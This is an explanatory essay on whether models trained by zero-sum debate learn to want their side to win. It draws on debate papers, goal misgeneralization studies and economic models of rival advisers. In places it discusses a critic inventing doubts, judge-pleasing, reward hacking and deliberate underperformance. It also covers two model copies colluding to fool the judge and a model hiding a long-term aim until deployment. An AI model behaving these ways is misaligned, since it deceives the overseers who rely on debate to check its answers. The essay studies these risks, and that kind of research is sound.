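# Do AI models trained on zero-sum debate learn to want their side to win?

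## How zero-sum debate training works and what it leaves open

Debate training trains AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue before a judge, either a person or another model. The judge picks a winner, and one side gains exactly as much reward as the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Researchers have since devised many variants, including the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) still treats the zero-sum game of winning the argument as the standard approach.

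In zero-sum debate, a model earns reward when the judge decides for its side. The model may learn to want its side to win, but it may instead learn to be persuasive, to please judges, or to do whatever job the prompt describes. These can look much the same during training. The difference matters later, when people rely on the model in situations where it gets no reward.

### The 2018 game

In the simplest version, both models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick whichever agent "said the most useful true thing". In many later versions, a proposer gives an answer and a critic attacks it. Models that argue one side of a question before a judge in any of these versions are called advocates, or debaters.

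"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The full case for an answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path through it. That path counts as evidence about the whole tree only because two strong opponents chose it.

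The hope behind the design is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2²⁰, which is about a million, and how many are in each half of that range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is false, at least one half's count must also be false, and Bob identifies it. Alice then has to split that half and give a count for each part, and Bob again identifies a false one. After twenty splits, they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

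Irving and colleagues support this with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing power who only checks proposed answers can settle problems in the class NP. The same judge, watching perfectly played debates, can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and includes problems such as finding perfect play in any competitive game of limited length. They present this as an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly and real judges have biases. One known obstacle is the obfuscated argument, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes as an argument with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

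The 2018 paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two players, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that received only those pixels. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% under debate. A search program chose the players' pixels and neither player learned anything, so the result is evidence about the game but not about what a player would learn from training.

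In the original design, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues saw this as an advantage because no debater was rewarded specifically for fooling the judge. Some later experiments assigned each debater a side, right or wrong. In a proposer–critic game, the role determines the critic's side, because the critic gets more reward whenever the judge rejects the answer, whether or not it is correct.

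### One training step

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at Google DeepMind in which one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both the proposer, Alice, and the critic, Bob. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as judge, and its weights don't change during training.

The step starts with a competition-style mathematics problem. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution that the others can read. Bob reads it, also reasons in private, and writes a short critique. The judge, a language model, reads the problem, solution and critique and votes on whether Alice's final answer is correct. A single vote is noisy, so Kenton and colleagues sample eight. If six are for Alice, her reward r is 6/8 = 0.75 and Bob's is 1 − r = 0.25. The researchers use an answer key only to measure how accurate Alice has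 become, not to set the rewards.

These rewards add up to one, so strictly speaking the game is constant-sum. Subtracting a half from each gives 0.25 and −0.25, which add up to zero. Shifting every payoff by the same amount doesn't change how each player ranks its options, so the equilibria (pairs of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) stay the same. Penalties for overlong critiques and bad formatting make the game slightly different from constant-sum, since Bob can lose reward that Alice never receives.

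Then comes the update. DeepMind's algorithm is proprietary, but the usual family of methods, called policy gradients, works roughly as follows. The model makes several attempts at the same turn, and the trainer compares the reward R of each attempt with the group's average R̄. For each attempt, the weights θ move in proportion to

(R − R̄) · ∇θ log πθ(text | question, transcript, role)

where πθ is the probability that the model gives to the text it wrote. Say Bob writes four critiques of one solution, and they win 2, 2, 5 and 3 of the eight votes. The rewards are 0.25, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.375, and their average is 0.375. The update pushes up the probability of the critique that won five votes, pushes down the two that won two, and gives the remaining one no push either way. Nothing in the arithmetic depends on *why* the best critique did better. It may have found a real mistake, or it may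 have used capital letters on a judge that gives way to emphasis.

Debate training is kept zero-sum because other rules can reward debaters for hiding flaws or agreeing on lies. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* describes a debater who has spotted a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Raising it would improve the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but with a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should raise the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but does better to keep quiet if both sides lose an inconclusive debate. Irving and colleagues saw a similar problem with rewarding both sides for honesty. Nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, so two debaters could settle on consistent lies and both be rewarded. Even so, they acknowledged that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds dangerous.

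### One model in both seats

Alice and Bob share one set of weights. Roughly half of each batch trains the model as Alice and half as Bob. This is self-play, the method that produced superhuman Go programs. Irving and colleagues favoured it partly because it keeps the debaters evenly matched. A much stronger debater might get away with lies that its opponent could not refute.

Because both debaters share the same weights, only some kinds of wish to win could fit the training. A fixed desire for Alice to win would help in the half of the batch where the model plays Alice and hurt in the other half. A desire for high total reward across both seats would leave the model indifferent between verdicts, because the total is always one, apart from penalties. So if training does instil a wish to win, it has to be a wish for the judge to decide for whichever side the prompt has assigned.

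Anthropic's 2026 account of what it calls the persona selection model compares a language model to an actor or author who can simulate many characters. On this view, a role-dependent goal of this kind is not so strange, since an actor can play the prosecutor one night and defence counsel the next. But the comparison doesn't settle whether the model wants its side to win. An actor may deliver a closing speech superbly without caring how the jury votes, and the reward in debate training depends only on the speech and the vote. It is also unclear what happens to a role-dependent wish when a prompt assigns no side.

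### Reward, behaviour and goal

The phrase "trained to win" conflates the reward rule, the model's behaviour and its learned goal. The reward rule converts votes into numbers, here r and 1 − r. The behaviour is what the model writes, and training updates make some of it more frequent and some rarer. The learned goal is the outcome that best explains the model's choices, including those in situations unlike training. Engineers write the reward rule and can observe the behaviour, but they have to infer the goal.

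A video-game experiment shows that an agent's behaviour can fit a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave 0. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get to the right-hand end" explained its choices better than "get the coin". Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the effect and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level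 could then reach coins anywhere in the level.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that in policy-gradient methods generally, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the trained model does not end up pursuing reward by default. Similarly, evolution selected for offspring but did not produce people who care chiefly about having as many as possible. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (Mallen, 2026) raises a practical worry that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once people are using the model, depending on what motivated that behaviour.

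In debate training, quite a few learned goals would account for a good record:

- The model prefers its side to win, whichever side that is, and picks arguments for their effect on the verdict.
- It aims to write what the judge likes, whatever that does for its own case. This is judge-pleasing.
- It seeks the reward itself, and cares about verdicts only while they bring reward.
- It tries to be right, and wins because correct answers and sound objections tend to win.
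- It tries to be helpful, and argues hard because the prompt asked it to.
- It has some unrelated long-term aim, and plays well so that it will reach deployment with that aim intact.
- It has no single goal, only a bundle of habits (find the skipped step, sound certain, never concede) that happened to pay.

Persuasiveness isn't on the list because it is a skill, and a model with any of these goals could have it.

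Suppose a trained critic finds nothing wrong with a solution, and the user then asks whether the solution is sound. A critic that wants its side to win has a motive to invent a doubt. A critic that is trying to be right will say yes. One that wants to please will look for hints of what the user hopes to hear. It is hard to tell these critics apart from their behavior in training, because a critic that endorses the solution usually gets a low reward whether or not the solution is correct. In the DeepMind run, even a critic whose prompt told it to confirm correct solutions ended up attacking nearly everything. That is evidence against the critic simply obeying its prompt or caring only about truth, but it fits most of the other goals about equally well.

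### Two uses of debate

How much this matters depends on what the debate is used for. One use is to train a model that will later answer alone. Irving and colleagues noted that at test time the debate can stop once the debaters have stated their answers. In a post that accompanies the DeepMind paper and shares its title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only Alice's first response. They picture Bob as a highly motivated defence attorney who makes the strongest available case against Alice's solution, whether or not it is correct. They would still regard the protocol as working if Bob lied.

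For this purpose, Bob's goals matter only through their effect on the critiques. A critic that stops finding flaws loses reward, and later updates tend to push it to find them again. A model that deliberately avoided good strategies could escape that pressure, which Buhl and colleagues consider a serious worry. Alice's learned goals still matter because that half of the model is used after training, but they matter as any AI system's goals would, since Alice no longer has an opponent to beat.

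In the other use, debate continues after training, with opposed advisers informing whoever has to decide. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes human-moderated debate in which people rely on an answer only once they understand why it is correct. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets out a scheme in which the models still debate at the time of use, without human feedback, and the user trusts model A's output unless model B points out a flaw.

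That makes B's silence evidence, and its worth depends on how hard B was looking. Suppose one answer in five is wrong and B never objects to a right one. If B exposes 90% of the wrong answers, an answer that draws no objection has about a 2% chance of being wrong. If B exposes only 30% of them, the chance is about 15%, not much better than the 20% with no critic. The user sees the same lack of objection in both cases.

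During training, the reward keeps the critic trying. After training, the weights may no longer change, and then a critic that slackens or sides with its opponent is not penalised. Any effort it makes has to come from what it has already learned. Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win, and that models that were already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They suggest training models for debate first and then sometimes running full debates during use to catch bad behaviour, which assumes that the models will still oppose each other after training. Buhl and colleagues prefer not to rely on this assumption and propose continuing to debate and retrain throughout deployment. Economists have theorems on when rival advisers will reveal everything a decision-maker needs to know, but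 these assume that the advisers already have opposed preferences.

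## What theories of competing advisers assume about preferences

Economists who model rival advisers usually have courts, lobbying or advertising in mind, but their models have much the same parts as a debate. The judge doesn't know some fact, which economists call the state. One or more advisers provide information about it, and the judge acts on what she then believes. Each adviser has a payoff function, which assigns a number to every action the judge might take and may also depend on the state. The economist specifies this function at the start, and it defines what the adviser wants. The theorems describe equilibria, in which every adviser does as well as it can by its own payoff function, given what the others do.

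To apply the theorems to a trained model, we would have to treat its learned goal as the payoff function. Nobody writes that goal down, so it helps to know which goals would meet the theorems' assumptions.

### Advisers who can hide things but not lie

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies advisers with verifiable information, who can withhold a document but can't forge one. A judge with one such adviser may not need a competing one. Suppose a seller can prove how good a product is on a scale from one to ten, and the buyer knows this. A seller whose product is a ten will show the proof. The buyer can then infer that a silent seller's product is a nine at best, so a seller with a nine will show the proof too. The same reasoning applies down the scale until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call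 this unraveling.

Milgrom and Roberts found that a decision-maker may not need competing advisers if they are suspicious and know what an adviser could have proved and what that adviser wants. Competition generally isn't enough to protect an unsophisticated decision-maker, but if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication. This is the case that matters for debate, where the judge is supposed to know less than the advocates.

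Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give Milgrom and Roberts's condition for full revelation, which is that in each state some adviser must want that state known. If the judge held a mistaken or vague belief, that adviser would prove the true state, so only full revelation can be an equilibrium. A debate over whether to accept an answer seems to meet this condition if we assume that the proposer wants acceptance and the critic wants rejection. The proposer then wants the judge to know when the answer is right, and the critic wants the judge to know when it is wrong.

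Unraveling is also less dependable when the judge has few options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) analyses a receiver who chooses from a finite set of actions, and concludes that full revelation may not be the only relevant outcome even when the sender can prove any true fact. If a buyer can purchase any fraction of a product, the seller has a reason to prove every bit of quality. But when a judge must decide yes or no, an adviser who wants a yes can group weak cases with strong ones, as long as the mixture is good enough for the judge to accept.

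### An illustration with one claim

This example takes its numbers from the story of a prosecutor and a court in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A claim is true with probability 0.3. The judge accepts it if, after hearing the evidence, she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be true. Alice wants the judge to accept the claim whether or not it is true. Alice doesn't know whether it is, but she chooses what test to run and must report the result honestly.

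If Alice runs no test, the judge rejects every claim. A perfect test would get Alice acceptance 30% of the time. Her best test is one that always comes out favourable when the claim is true and also comes out favourable in three-sevenths of the cases where it is false. The probability of a favourable result is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

and exactly half of the favourable results belong to true claims. The judge is at 0.5, so she accepts. Alice gets her way 60% of the time, although the judge knows that 70% of claims are false and knows how Alice designed the test. The judge gains nothing from it. She is right 70% of the time, as she would be if she ignored Alice and rejected everything.

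Now add a second adviser, Bob, who can run any test he likes for free and can build on Alice's. If Bob wants rejection, acceptance falls to 30%, and every accepted claim is true. When the evidence so far leaves the judge's probability that the claim is true above 0 but below 0.5, she is going to reject it, so Alice has nothing to lose from further evidence and might gain. When that probability is at least 0.5 but below 1, the judge is going to accept, so Bob is the one with nothing to lose. Both advisers are content to stop only when the probability is 0 or 1. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, prove a general version: a belief can be an equilibrium outcome only if no adviser would gain by adding information at that point.

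If Bob shares Alice's aim, acceptance stays at 60% in the least informative equilibrium, but there are others. If both advisers reveal everything, neither can undo this alone, so full revelation is also an equilibrium, even if both would hate it. Gentzkow and Kamenica call this prediction "seemingly unappealing" and see a case for picking the least informative equilibrium, which all the advisers weakly prefer to any more informative one.

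Between these extremes, let Bob get λ when the judge rejects and 1 − λ when she accepts. If he reveals the truth on top of Alice's test, acceptance drops from 60% to 30%, and his expected payoff changes by

0.3 × [λ − (1 − λ)] = 0.3(2λ − 1)

This is positive whenever λ is above 0.5. So if disclosure is free, a Bob who barely prefers rejection, at λ = 0.51, is as useful to the judge as one who cares only about rejection.

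### Why zero-sum preferences leave no doubt

Bob had an easy job in that example because he could fit his evidence to Alice's findings. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) studies a harder case, in which the advisers choose their investigations at the same time and the results are independent given the truth. For example, two lobbies might each commission a report from their own scientists. The advisers' payoffs depend on the judge's final belief and always add up to zero.

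Ravindran and Cui prove that the judge learns the true state in every equilibrium if and only if, for each pair of states, some adviser's payoff is nonlinear in the judge's belief between them. If the payoff were linear, the adviser would be indifferent to further information about that pair, because the possible gains and losses would cancel. Payoffs that depend on a verdict aren't linear when the two states call for different verdicts, because they jump at the belief where the judge changes her verdict. Ravindran and Cui describe linearity as a knife-edge case, so they conclude that zero-sum preferences typically produce full revelation.

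In Ravindran and Cui's proof, each adviser could reveal everything alone, so neither will accept less than it would get from full revelation. Since the payoffs add up to zero, neither can get more. Suppose that Alice's investigation sometimes leaves the judge in doubt. At most beliefs that leave the judge in doubt, one adviser does better than under full revelation and the other does worse. Ravindran and Cui show that some adviser can then find a test with one very strong result, which pushes the judge's belief into a region that favours that adviser whenever the other side has left room for doubt. In every other case the test reveals the truth. This test would give the adviser more than full revelation would, which the first step ruled out. So in equilibrium the judge is left with no doubt.

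Alice's 60% test shows how exposed a bluff is. Suppose Bob answers it with an independent test that clears a true claim only one time in ten and otherwise returns "doubtful", as it always does for false claims. When Alice's result is favourable and Bob's is "doubtful", the probability that the claim is true is

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.30) ≈ 0.47

and the judge rejects. Acceptance falls to 3%, when Alice could have had 30% by revealing the truth. Bob's test is no more honest than hers was, and it makes the judge reject most of the true claims. It helps the judge only because Alice can see it coming and has a reason not to leave the opening.

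Real judges usually pick from a short list of verdicts. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) object in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that Ravindran and Cui's nonlinearity condition can't hold when there are more states than actions, because some states must then share a best action. This is correct, but Ravindran and Cui show that with finitely many actions the judge generally still learns enough to choose the right one. In their example, a politician deciding on a climate law would pass the strong version whether the threat is medium or high. An oil lobby and an environmental lobby may leave her unsure which it is, but either can expose a low threat when that would help its case. For debate, this means that opposed advocates could lead the judge to the right verdict without giving her the reasons for it.

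Ravindran and Cui also prove that as payoffs approach zero-sum, with the nonlinearity condition holding in the limit, every convergent sequence of equilibria approaches full revelation. A slight departure from zero-sum preferences, such as a small dislike of long critiques, therefore needn't prevent nearly full revelation. However, the result concerns a limit and gives no figure for how close to zero-sum the payoffs must be.

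They warn that further away, more disagreement can mean less information. They find cases where adding an adviser creates an equilibrium strictly less informative than any possible without that adviser, and cases where two advisers who already disagree somewhat reveal less when their disagreement grows. Gentzkow and Kamenica get the opposite answer when each adviser can tailor its evidence to the others'. They write two advisers' payoffs as f + bg and f − bg, where f is a shared interest and b measures how opposed the advisers are. As b rises, the set of equilibria shrinks towards full revelation, so more opposition never makes the set less informative.

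It isn't clear which of these models is closer to debate. A critic reads the solution before attacking it, which looks like tailoring. But Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the critic can produce any evidence at no cost and that the advisers move simultaneously. Debaters usually take turns, which weakens the guarantees. Ravindran and Cui show that some preferences force full revelation when advisers move simultaneously but not when they move in order. An adviser who moves early may withhold something useful because it would provoke a reply that makes things worse for that adviser.

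### What each adviser must be able to reveal

Opposed preferences don't help a judge if the advisers can't act on them. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* describes two drug companies whose competition for the same patients keeps those patients ignorant. Each drug works well for a given patient with probability 0.2. Half of the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work. Each company can either reveal how well its own drug works for each patient or reveal nothing.

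If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one reveals, it sells to 20% and the other sells to 40%, because most patients learn that the first company's drug won't help them. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. Both companies would sell more if both revealed than if neither did, but each sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does. So both stay silent and patients learn nothing, whereas they would have learned everything if the companies had colluded.

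The problem disappears if each company can test its rival's drug, since each would gladly publish the other's failures. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this into a condition they call Blackwell-connected, after the statistician David Blackwell's ranking of experiments by informativeness. A setting is Blackwell-connected if, whatever the other advisers are doing, each adviser could bring about any more informative feasible outcome on its own. In particular, each adviser could reveal alone anything that they could all reveal together. The condition can fail even if each adviser can reveal the whole truth. For instance, if every adviser who runs any trials must run at least two, nobody can add exactly one trial to what the others have done.

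Their main result is that collusion can't produce a more informative outcome than competition, whatever the advisers' preferences, if and only if the setting is Blackwell-connected. To prove the "if" direction, suppose the collusive outcome were more informative than some equilibrium. Collusion maximises the advisers' total payoff, so at least one adviser must prefer the collusive outcome. In a Blackwell-connected setting, that adviser could bring it about alone, which contradicts the assumption that the other outcome was an equilibrium. The result doesn't guarantee full revelation, because collusion and competition may both leave the judge ignorant if every adviser wants her to be.

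Debate has one of the features that the drug companies lacked, since a critic's job is to expose faults in someone else's answer. But a critic that can't find a flaw, or can't make the judge understand it, is like a company that isn't allowed to run the trial. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no adviser can drown out another's information with a mass of useless messages. In their models the worst an adviser can do is say nothing, but a debater can do much worse, for example by making an obfuscated argument.

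Even advisers with exactly opposed preferences can fail to inform the judge when their options are poor. Ravindran and Cui construct a zero-sum case in which each of two advisers has three tests to choose from: an uninformative one, an almost uninformative one, and a fairly informative one that suits that adviser. Either adviser alone would choose the fairly informative test, but when they compete, the only equilibrium is for both to choose the almost uninformative one, because it moves the judge's belief just off the points where the opponent would benefit. The advisers don't need every conceivable test, however. If each can repeat one informative trial as often as it likes, or simply reveal the truth, the judge generally learns enough to act correctly.

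### When disclosure costs something

So far, disclosure has not reduced the advisers' payoffs. Suppose instead that checking a claim and showing the judge the result reduces Bob's payoff by 0.1, and that he sees Alice's result before deciding whether to check. If her result is unfavourable, the judge will reject anyway. If it is favourable, there is an even chance that the claim is false, and exposing a false claim is worth λ − (1 − λ) = 2λ − 1 to Bob. Checking is therefore worth 0.5(2λ − 1), or λ − 0.5, before subtracting the 0.1, so he gains from it only if λ is above 0.6.

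The threshold for λ depends on when Bob incurs the cost of 0.1. If he has to incur it before he sees Alice's result, checking is worth only 0.3(2λ − 1), so λ must be above about 0.67. If he already knows that the claim is false, and the 0.1 is the cost of explaining why, λ only has to be above 0.55.

Alice can also adapt. She can make her favourable results just reliable enough that checking them isn't worth Bob's while. Against a Bob with λ = 1, this means that 90% of favourable results must belong to true claims, since he then has only one chance in ten of finding something. Such results can come up at most 0.3/0.9, or one time in three. If Bob cares less, Alice gets away with more:

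| Second adviser | Judge accepts | Accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| None, or one who shares Alice's aim | 60% | 50% |
| Any λ above 0.5, free disclosure | 30% | 0% |
| λ = 1, checking costs 0.1 | 33% | 10% |
| λ = 0.75, checking costs 0.1 | 37.5% | 20% |
| λ = 0.6 or lower, checking costs 0.1 | 60% | 50% |

Only the direction of Bob's preference mattered when disclosure took no effort, but once checking takes effort, the strength of that preference matters too. A language model doesn't get tired, so it isn't obvious what would deter it in the same way. A limit or penalty on length might, as might the risk of confusing the judge. If something like this applies, a critic with only a mild preference for winning would still report flaws that are easy to find and explain, but not those that take a lot of work.

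When showing evidence is costly, a judge can also end up worse off with two advisers than with one. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies advisers who may each hold a separate piece of evidence, and who can either show it or pretend to have none. If showing it is free, each adviser shows exactly what it would show alone. If showing it is costly, each shows less when the other shows more. An adviser who stays silent expects the other's evidence, on average, to move the judge towards what the silent adviser believes is true. Silence then hurts its case less, so it avoids the cost of showing its evidence. This happens even when the two advisers want opposite things.

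A cost of *concealing* evidence has the reverse effect. Each adviser then discloses more because the other does, and a second adviser always helps. For debate, this suggests that penalties for long critiques discourage disclosure and that penalties for withholding a known flaw would encourage it, although a trainer would have to find out what the critic knew to apply the second kind. The parallel is loose, because Kartik and colleagues give each adviser independent evidence, whereas a proposer and a critic are mostly looking at the same solution.

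Debaters can also lie outright, which none of these advisers could do. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) allows false reports but imposes a penalty that grows with the size of the lie, like the damage to a newspaper's reputation. The judge again chooses between two actions. A second source with the opposite bias restrains the first but adds its own distortions. Under the paper's rule for choosing among the many equilibria, the judge gains if the second source's penalty for lying is high enough. As that penalty rises, the mistakes the second source causes disappear while its restraining effect remains. If the penalty is low for both sources, adding the second doesn't guarantee an improvement. In a debate, the penalty has to come from the judge's own checks or the opponent's rebuttals, and a weak judge may not impose much of one.

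An adviser also needs a reason to look for evidence in the first place. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider an employer who needs agents to gather information but can't see how hard they work and can base their wages only on the final decision. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result, the employer does better with two advocates who have opposed interests than with one unbiased agent, because the pair either produces more information or costs less in wages. A single agent is hard to reward because evidence for a proposal and evidence against it tend to cancel out. An agent who works hard and finds both may leave the decision the same as if they had found nothing, so a wage tied to the decision can't reward the work. Each advocate looks for only one kind of evidence and is paid when it changes the decision.

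The argument that a wage motivates advocates to search is probably the best economic argument for keeping debate adversarial, since finding a subtle error in a long proof is mostly a matter of search. It holds only if the advocates want the wage and can still earn it when they decide how hard to look.

### Opposition is sufficient but not necessary

Milgrom and Roberts's condition requires that in each state at least one adviser wants the truth known. Two advisers with opposite aims satisfy it, but so does one adviser who always wants the truth known, whatever the other is like. In the illustration, a Bob who is paid for correct verdicts would expose every false claim Alice made, and acceptance would fall to 30%, just as it did with a Bob who wanted rejection. He would also leave the true claims alone, which the Bob who wants rejection does only because Alice has proved them.

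The condition fails when there is a state that both advisers would rather hide. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) gives an example in which a policymaker hears from two experts, each almost certain to be biased in favour of a policy. Both recommend it, and the policymaker goes along. A biased expert gets the best possible result unless the policy is harmful and the other expert happens to be unbiased. An honest expert can therefore spoil the result for a biased one without being against the policy.

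Collina and colleagues offer a way to make "no shared bias" precise. They consider a user who consults several AI advisers, none of them well aligned with the user. Write u for the user's utility and Uᵢ for that of adviser i. Their condition is that some set of non-negative weights wᵢ and some constant c make

u ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c

for every action and every state. When a perfectly aligned adviser could have led the user to the best action, the user then does about as well in every equilibrium with the misaligned ones. Their example is a doctor who consults several medical models, each of which cares about the patient but also favours one company's drugs. If all the companies are represented, the biases cancel in the average.

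Suppose Alice's utility is u plus a bonus b if the judge accepts, and Bob's is u minus b if the judge accepts. The average of the two is u. If both advisers get the bonus for acceptance, no weighting can remove it without also removing u, and adding more advisers of the same kind doesn't help. Two advocates who care *only* about the verdict also fail this condition, because no weighted sum of a preference for "accept" and a preference for "reject" gives a preference for correct verdicts. Ravindran and Cui's theorem covers advisers like that, whereas Collina and colleagues cover advisers who care partly about the user and are biased in different directions.

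Debate training might instil some goals that are the same in both roles. If a proposer and a critic both want to please the judge, both may prefer that she accept the answer when she visibly hopes it is right. Two copies of one model might also collude. In either case, the prompts still assign opposite sides, and the transcript may still read like an argument.

### Preferences and past pay

All of these theorems take the advisers' present preferences as given, and none refers to how the advisers acquired them. Suppose Bob is a lawyer who for twenty years earned money only when the judge rejected a claim, and who now draws a fixed salary. His pay record is consistent with three different preferences. He may have come to love winning, in which case the theorems still apply to him. He may care about getting things right, in which case the judge is also well served. Or he may have liked only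 the money, and now see no reason to read the case closely.

Dewatripont and Tirole's model comes closest to treating pay as the motive, but its advocates work for a wage they have yet to receive, while a critic that has finished training may have no further reward to expect. The reward rule sets the critic's λ to 1, but the theorems depend on the λ the critic has learned.

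## The view that training to win produces a system that tries to win

One view is that a capable enough critic will come to want roughly what its reward rule rewards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a similar view in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, writing that if a reinforcement-learning agent (one trained by reward) has a final goal, it is "to maximize future reward". Alex Turner called this nonsense in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), having argued in 2022 that trained models don't pursue reward by default. He also asked how many alignment techniques assume an AI motivated by its training signal, and gave debate as an example.

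In the discussion that followed, one commenter replied that debate doesn't presuppose this. The 2018 paper includes some theory in which each agent maximises its chance of winning, but the commenter thought debate made sense as a training method without that assumption. Ryan Greenblatt agreed and thought debate could be useful even if the advocates' motives were bad.

Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 paper, saw a closer link between training and motivation. He described debate as "an attempt at writing down a less hackable reward function", and thought it sensible to say that reinforcement learning tries to increase reward. He reasoned that if it does, and if agents learn algorithms of their own during training, those agents will try to increase reward too. Irving recognised that Turner was distinguishing agents "optimized to increase reward" from agents "themselves motivated to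 increase reward". But he said the two cases "seem separated only by a capability gap", because strong agents will be stronger still if they acquire "algorithms that adapt to increase reward in different cases".

### From tricks to a general procedure

Irving's reply is short and leaves several steps implicit. For debate, the full argument would go something like this:

1. Training makes an advocate do more of whatever wins votes.
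2. If the questions and opponents keep changing, tricks that work only in particular cases stop paying.
3. A general procedure for working out what would win a new debate then does better than a list of habits.
4. So a strong enough advocate ends up with such a procedure, and is trying to win.

The first claim just describes the update rule. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Irving gave an example that supports the second. He said that a Go model trained to beat one opponent of fixed strength soon becomes a bad player, because it learns whatever works against that opponent and then loses heavily to a strong one. Irving, once a decent amateur, found that his own game got worse when he played too many weak opponents. Self-play reduces this problem because the opponent improves along with the model.

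But variety only removes tricks that depend on what is varied. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) distinguishes hacks that rely on idiosyncratic moves, like those early systems found in Atari games, from hacky behaviour that generalises. In the DeepMind run, the problems varied and both debaters changed during training, but the judge's weights stayed the same. Training would therefore have kept rewarding a habit that swayed this judge on every problem. Training with many different judges would make such habits less reliable. It would also favour an advocate that could work out what kind of judge it was facing, which is closer to what Irving has in mind.

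*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), a conversation between the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky, includes an argument similar to the third claim. Shah summarizes Yudkowsky as arguing that "long lists of shallow heuristics" are unlikely to produce plans that greatly affect the world, and that developers who keep selecting for systems that do impressive things will eventually get systems that forecast consequences, anticipate obstacles and look for ways around them.

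A critic that was trying to win might draft several objections, predict the proposer's answer to each and the judge's reaction to the exchange, and choose the best objection. Language models that reason privately before they write have room to do this. A critic that had only learned a list of habits, such as looking for a skipped step and sounding certain about it, would do badly on a solution that skipped no steps but contained a false one.

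Shah expects heuristics to gradually become less shallow, whereas he thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper break between heuristics and real planning. If Shah is right, advocates may spend a long period planning a little and relying on habit for the rest, and during that period the question of whether they are trying to win would have no clear answer.

Irving's claim is about "sufficiently strong agents", so finding that a weak advocate relies on habits doesn't refute it. He told 80,000 Hours that when current models try to reason back and forth with an opponent, their accuracy decays and the exchange breaks down after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours. Irving doesn't specify how strong an agent has to be, which makes his argument hard to test.

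### How a simple rule can produce a planner

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued in the discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that some systems clearly pursue reward. One example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games such as Go and chess. It combines a neural network that estimates how good a position is with a search through possible continuations. If the search goes on long enough, it reaches finished games and uses their actual results, so errors in the network's estimates stop mattering.

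Gwern noted that programs of this kind were known for sacrificing pieces or territory when ahead, to make victory more certain, and for taking big risks when behind. They got a reward for winning and nothing extra for winning by more. Gwern wrote that such a program is "very pleased to lose if that results in a higher reward". Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from its network, which plays extremely well even without search.

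AlphaZero's designers wrote its search procedure and gave it the rules for deciding who has won, while a language model in debate training is given neither. But Gwern also argues that a simple learning rule can produce a more sophisticated learner inside the system it trains. Evolution, for instance, mostly makes more of whatever reproduces, yet it produced animals that learn during their lifetimes and people who plan.

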